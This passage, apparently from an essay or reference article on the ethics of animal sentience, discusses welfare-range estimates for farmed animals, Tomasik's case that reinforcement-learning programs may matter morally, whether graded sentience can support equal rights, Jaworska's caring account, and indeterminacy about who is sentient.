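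Broom and Akhtar give good reasons to doubt that less thought always means less suffering. But understanding eases suffering only when the facts are comforting. A man with an incurable pain may suffer more because he understands that it will never stop. Thought also seems to affect dread and regret much more than how bad a burn feels at the time. Roger's severe amnesia, for example, did not stop him from finding icy water extremely unpleasant.

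Some people go further and suggest that simpler animals feel more intense pain. If animals learn what to avoid through pain, slow learners may need stronger pain. This is possible, but natural selection could also have made slow learners respond more strongly to mild pain.

An animal's welfare range may be narrower than a human's even if its ordinary pains are worse, because the range depends on the best and worst states the animal can experience. If a human can feel the same agony as a fish and also despair about it, the human's worst possible state may be worse than the fish's, although most humans never experience it. This assumes that despair makes agony worse. There may instead be a limit to how bad a single moment can be, which severe pain alone could reach.

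### Estimates of welfare ranges

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities published estimates of the welfare ranges of eleven kinds of farmed animal. The team, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, assumed that welfare consists entirely of good and bad feelings. They reviewed evidence for more than 90 traits that might indicate how intense or varied an animal's feelings are, including anxiety-like behaviour and various kinds of learning. They then used several models to turn these traits into welfare ranges, most of which gave wider ranges to animals with more of the traits. Another model was based on the number of neurons, and one allowed for the possibility that thought dilutes feelings, so that animals that think less may feel more intensely.

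The team ran the models many times, varying the inputs to reflect their uncertainty, and combined the results. They also adjusted the estimates for the probability that each animal is sentient at all. The human range is 1, and 90% of the simulated values for each animal lie between the low and high figures in this selection.

| Animal | Low | Median | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
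| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The estimates are very uncertain. The median for shrimp is about a thirtieth of the human range, but the high figure is greater than the whole human range. Because the figures are adjusted for sentience, a low one may reflect doubt about whether an animal feels anything, rather than weak feelings. An animal can also score low because few people have looked for the relevant traits in it.

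More fundamentally, nobody knows how the traits relate to intensity. A pig that can remember more kinds of events than a carp may have more to be distressed about, but each episode of distress isn't necessarily more intense. The ranking also depends on how the traits are weighted, as it does with the five dimensions of animal consciousness. The estimates are more useful for showing how different assumptions lead to different priorities than for establishing precise values, such as a range of 0.332 for chickens.

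Critics can also reject the assumption that only feelings matter to welfare. If friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people in themselves, humans' welfare range may be much wider than animals'. Fischer replies with the case of Tortured Tim, a man who has many such goods but is in terrible pain. Tim's life still seems to be going badly for him overall, which suggests that feelings account for a large part of the range. This is a good reason not to treat animals' ranges as negligible, though it does not show how much the other goods add to the human range.

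These numbers measure only the welfare that animals have at stake. Someone who agrees with Kagan would still multiply a chicken's welfare by a weight for its moral status, but someone who agrees with Singer would not.

### Very small weights for very simple systems

If moral weight falls gradually with sentience, it may never reach zero. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, accepts this for some simple computer programs. A reinforcement-learning program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high ones. Tomasik argues roughly as follows:

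1. Sentience, and with it moral importance, comes in degrees that depend on the number and complexity of certain mental operations.
2. Reinforcement-learning programs perform simplified versions of some operations found in animal brains.
3. These operations are relevant to an animal's well-being.
4. So the programs have a very small but nonzero degree of moral importance.

Tomasik illustrates the first step with a robot that measures light, temperature and its own energy. It sends whichever reading is furthest from its usual reward level to the rest of its system, and stores this reading in a memory that it can report on. This design roughly fits global workspace theory. Tomasik considers the robot marginally sentient, though most people would say that it feels nothing.

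He defends the continuum by appealing to the gradual evolution of brains. Gradual evolution is a reason to expect borderline cases of sentience, but not to think that some creatures are sentient to a small degree, so the first step of his argument needs more support.

Tomasik also argues that people who think sentience is all or nothing should still allow a small probability that such programs have experiences that matter. This claim is more cautious, but a small probability of mattering is different from mattering to a small degree. If a billion similar programs each definitely matter one thousandth as much as a mouse, together they matter as much as a million mice. If there is instead a one in a thousand chance that every program matters as much as a mouse, the expected importance is the same, but the programs most likely do not matter at all.

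Adding up tiny amounts of moral weight is controversial even when the beings are plainly sentient. The philosopher Jean Kazez doubts that the lives of enough squirrels must equal the value of one chimpanzee's life. If she is right, programs with very little moral weight need not create large obligations, however many copies exist. But she would have to explain how large the difference between two kinds of life must be before numbers can't make up for it.

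### Whether graded sentience can support equal rights

The legal scholar Raffael Fasel argues in *More Equal than Others* (2024) that sentience is a poor basis for equal legal rights because it comes in degrees. Some beings have more elaborate experiences, more intense sensations and stronger interests than others. If rights depend on sentience, a gorilla's rights should apparently outweigh a goldfish's, and one person's rights might outweigh another's. Fasel prefers to assign equal rights by species and to extend them beyond humans, perhaps starting with the great apes.

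Cochrane (2026) argues in *In defence of sentient rights* that all sentient beings have equal moral worth and the same basic rights. He acknowledges that they differ in what they experience and how intensely, but holds that they all have the capacity for good and bad experience.

Even if there are no borderline cases, this reply does not establish equality. In *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, Valadez criticises an earlier version of Cochrane's argument with an example from Federico Zuolo. A person either has money or does not, yet some people have much more than others.

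Cochrane's better answer is that worth may depend on having a property, not on how much of it one has. John Rawls, who based equality on moral capacities that people have in different degrees, compared them to points inside a circle. Some points are closer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside. For Cochrane, any sentient being is a subject with its own perspective and a stake in its own life. He quotes George Sher's remark that someone only half conscious has "no less complete a subjectivity" than a hyper-alert genius.

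This explains how moral status could be equal even if sentience varies, but it does not prove that only the presence of sentience matters. Kagan could accept that both the gorilla and the goldfish are subjects and still ask why a richer subjectivity should not count for more. Cochrane's best response is to ask what the extra weight would be for, since if the gorilla has more to lose, its stronger interests already reflect this.

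Cochrane accepts that a gorilla's interest in continuing to live is often stronger than a goldfish's. He has also argued that people may kill animals when they cannot otherwise survive. Valadez imagines a starving family lost in the wilderness with only fish to eat. He asks what remains of the fish's equal worth if the parents may kill it because humans have a stronger interest in living. One answer is that the family still may not kill the fish for a trivial reason. But if stronger interests can always override a right, the right adds little to a calculation of interests, so Cochrane needs to explain when it adds more.

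Valadez prefers to base levels of moral status on vulnerability and need rather than greater worth. Abuse in early life, for example, can leave a chimpanzee with lasting trauma that a frog probably could not suffer. This is a strong reason to protect the chimpanzee more, but equal consideration already provides that reason, because the chimpanzee has more at stake. Giving the chimpanzee's interests extra weight as well would repeat the double counting in the worked example.

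Cochrane proposes that if sentience comes in morally important degrees, everyone above a certain threshold should have equal rights. He thinks this threshold would be easier to set than one for moral personhood, which involves many different abilities. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) object to any use of degrees of sentience to decide who counts as a full member of political society. A threshold would exclude a being that hardly differed from one just above it. Graded standing would avoid the sharp cut-off but create something like a caste system, in which a person with partial anhedonia might rank below others. They add that there is no agreed method for measuring degrees of sentience, and that it would be insulting to make someone take a sentience test to prove their standing.

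These are strong objections to grading people's rights, but they have little force against comparing what people have at stake. Hospitals make that comparison whenever they treat the patient in the worst pain first, and the patient who has to wait does not have a lower moral status.

### Whether the capacity to care gives full standing

Some philosophers base higher moral status on what a being cares about rather than how much it feels. Harry Frankfurt distinguished caring about something from merely wanting it. A man who wants an ice cream may lose the desire on the way to the shop and not mind. A woman who cares about playing the cello wants her desire to play to continue, and would try to revive it if it began to fade. On Frankfurt's account, caring therefore involves a commitment to one's own desires. Most animals and very young children would be incapable of this reflective caring because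 it requires a second-order attitude.

Frankfurt was trying to explain what is distinctive about persons and how they guide their lives, not who has moral status. Agnieszka Jaworska connects the two questions in *Caring and Full Moral Standing* (2007), but she rejects the requirement of reflection. Her argument is roughly this:

1. To care about someone is to have a lasting pattern of emotions and desires that depend on how that person is doing, such as joy when things go well for them, fear when they are in danger and relief when they are safe.
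2. This takes some understanding of the person's situation, but no judgement about one's own desires.
3. Young children, and some people with Alzheimer's disease, can care in this way even if they cannot reflect on their attitudes.
4. A being that cares has attitudes that are truly its own, unlike a passing urge.
5. This emotional capacity is sufficient for full moral standing.

The first three steps are plausible. A three-year-old who worries when her brother is ill, tries to comfort him and is delighted when he gets better seems to care about him, even if she has never thought about her desire for him to be well. Her caring goes beyond the simplest first-order caring because it lasts over time and is about more than her own body, but it does not require Frankfurt's second-order commitment.

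The last step is harder to defend. The child's caring gives people a reason to respect what matters to her, for example by not separating her from her brother needlessly. It is less clear why her caring should also make her toothache matter more than an equal toothache in a being that cares about nobody. DeGrazia and Millum's question about personhood applies here too.

Jaworska treats the capacity to care as sufficient but not necessary for full moral standing, so newborns could have it for another reason. In a later paper, she and Julie Tannenbaum suggest that babies have a higher status than animals with similar abilities because they take part in relationships with people raising them to become persons. DeGrazia and Millum object that moral status should depend on the individual, not on how others treat it. Even if a society stopped caring for people with severe cognitive impairments,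 it would still be wrong to use them in harmful experiments.

Jaworska's argument could also extend full standing to some animals. An elephant that stays beside an injured companion and is calmer once the companion recovers may fit much of the pattern she describes. Showing this would require evidence of different emotions over a long period, since a single act of comforting could have a simpler explanation.

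### When there may be no fact about who is sentient

All these positions assume that there is a fact about which beings are sentient. François Kammerer argues that this may often be false, and that sentience would then be unsuited to its moral role. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, sets out the argument, in which "sentient" means capable of any conscious experience:

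1. For a wide range of beings, there is no fact of the matter about whether they are sentient.
2. If moral status depends on sentience, there is then no fact of the matter about whether those beings have moral status.
3. But moral status is not indeterminate for a wide range of beings.
4. So moral status does not depend on sentience.

The first premise rests on a doubt like Papineau's about what the word "conscious" refers to. Suppose human consciousness is the process of making information widely available within the brain. A rabbit's brain does something similar but not identical. People learned to use the word from their own experience, and that experience may not settle whether the rabbit's process is similar enough for the word to apply.

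Dung replies that this widespread indeterminacy follows from only one kind of physicalism. Physicalists of this kind think experience is physical but the ordinary concept of it contains almost no information about its physical nature, so little determines how the concept applies to rabbits. Other physicalists think the ordinary concept includes claims about what consciousness does, such as its connection to reports and flexible behaviour. Those claims could narrow down which process the word refers to, even if some of them turned out to be false.

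Dung recommends the second kind of physicalism partly because it preserves the moral importance of sentience. This is reasonable if one is more confident that pain matters than that any theory about the concept of consciousness is true, but it will not persuade someone who finds the first kind of physicalism much more convincing.

He accepts that some cases will be borderline, and his argument that these are harmless is stronger. Suppose people ought to give ten dollars a month to charity but are not obliged to give a million. A single cent can hardly make the difference between an obligation and none, so for some amounts there is probably no fact about whether people ought to give that much. Moral questions can therefore have borderline cases that have nothing to do with sentience. Accounts that base moral status on reasoning or preferences instead would have borderline cases too, because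 these capacities also developed gradually.

It remains unclear how to treat a borderline being. Being neither definitely sentient nor definitely not sentient is different from being half sentient, so it does not follow that such a being should get half the usual moral weight. Dung reports that Birch examined the options in 2022 and found none satisfactory, because they tended to treat a borderline being too much like one that definitely matters or too much like one that definitely does not.

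In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch offers a practical approach that does not require measuring sentience. If the evidence makes it realistically possible that an animal is sentient, people should consider proportionate precautions against causing it needless suffering. Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, judge whether a proposed precaution is acceptable in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary and consistent with how society treats similar risks. A panel might decide, for instance, that cooks should stun crabs before boiling them, without deciding how much a crab can suffer.

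The case for precaution is stronger when we are uncertain whether an animal is sentient than when there is no fact of the matter. If a crab either feels pain or does not, a cook who boils it alive risks doing something terrible without knowing it. If there is no fact of the matter, no undiscovered fact could make the cook wrong. But nobody can tell which of these situations the cook is in, so an easy precaution is sensible anyway. Choices are harder when helping one kind of animal means not helping another. A fund that can improve conditions for either a thousand pigs or a million shrimp cannot choose between them on the grounds that both may be sentient. It also needs at least a rough estimate of how much each animal has at stake.
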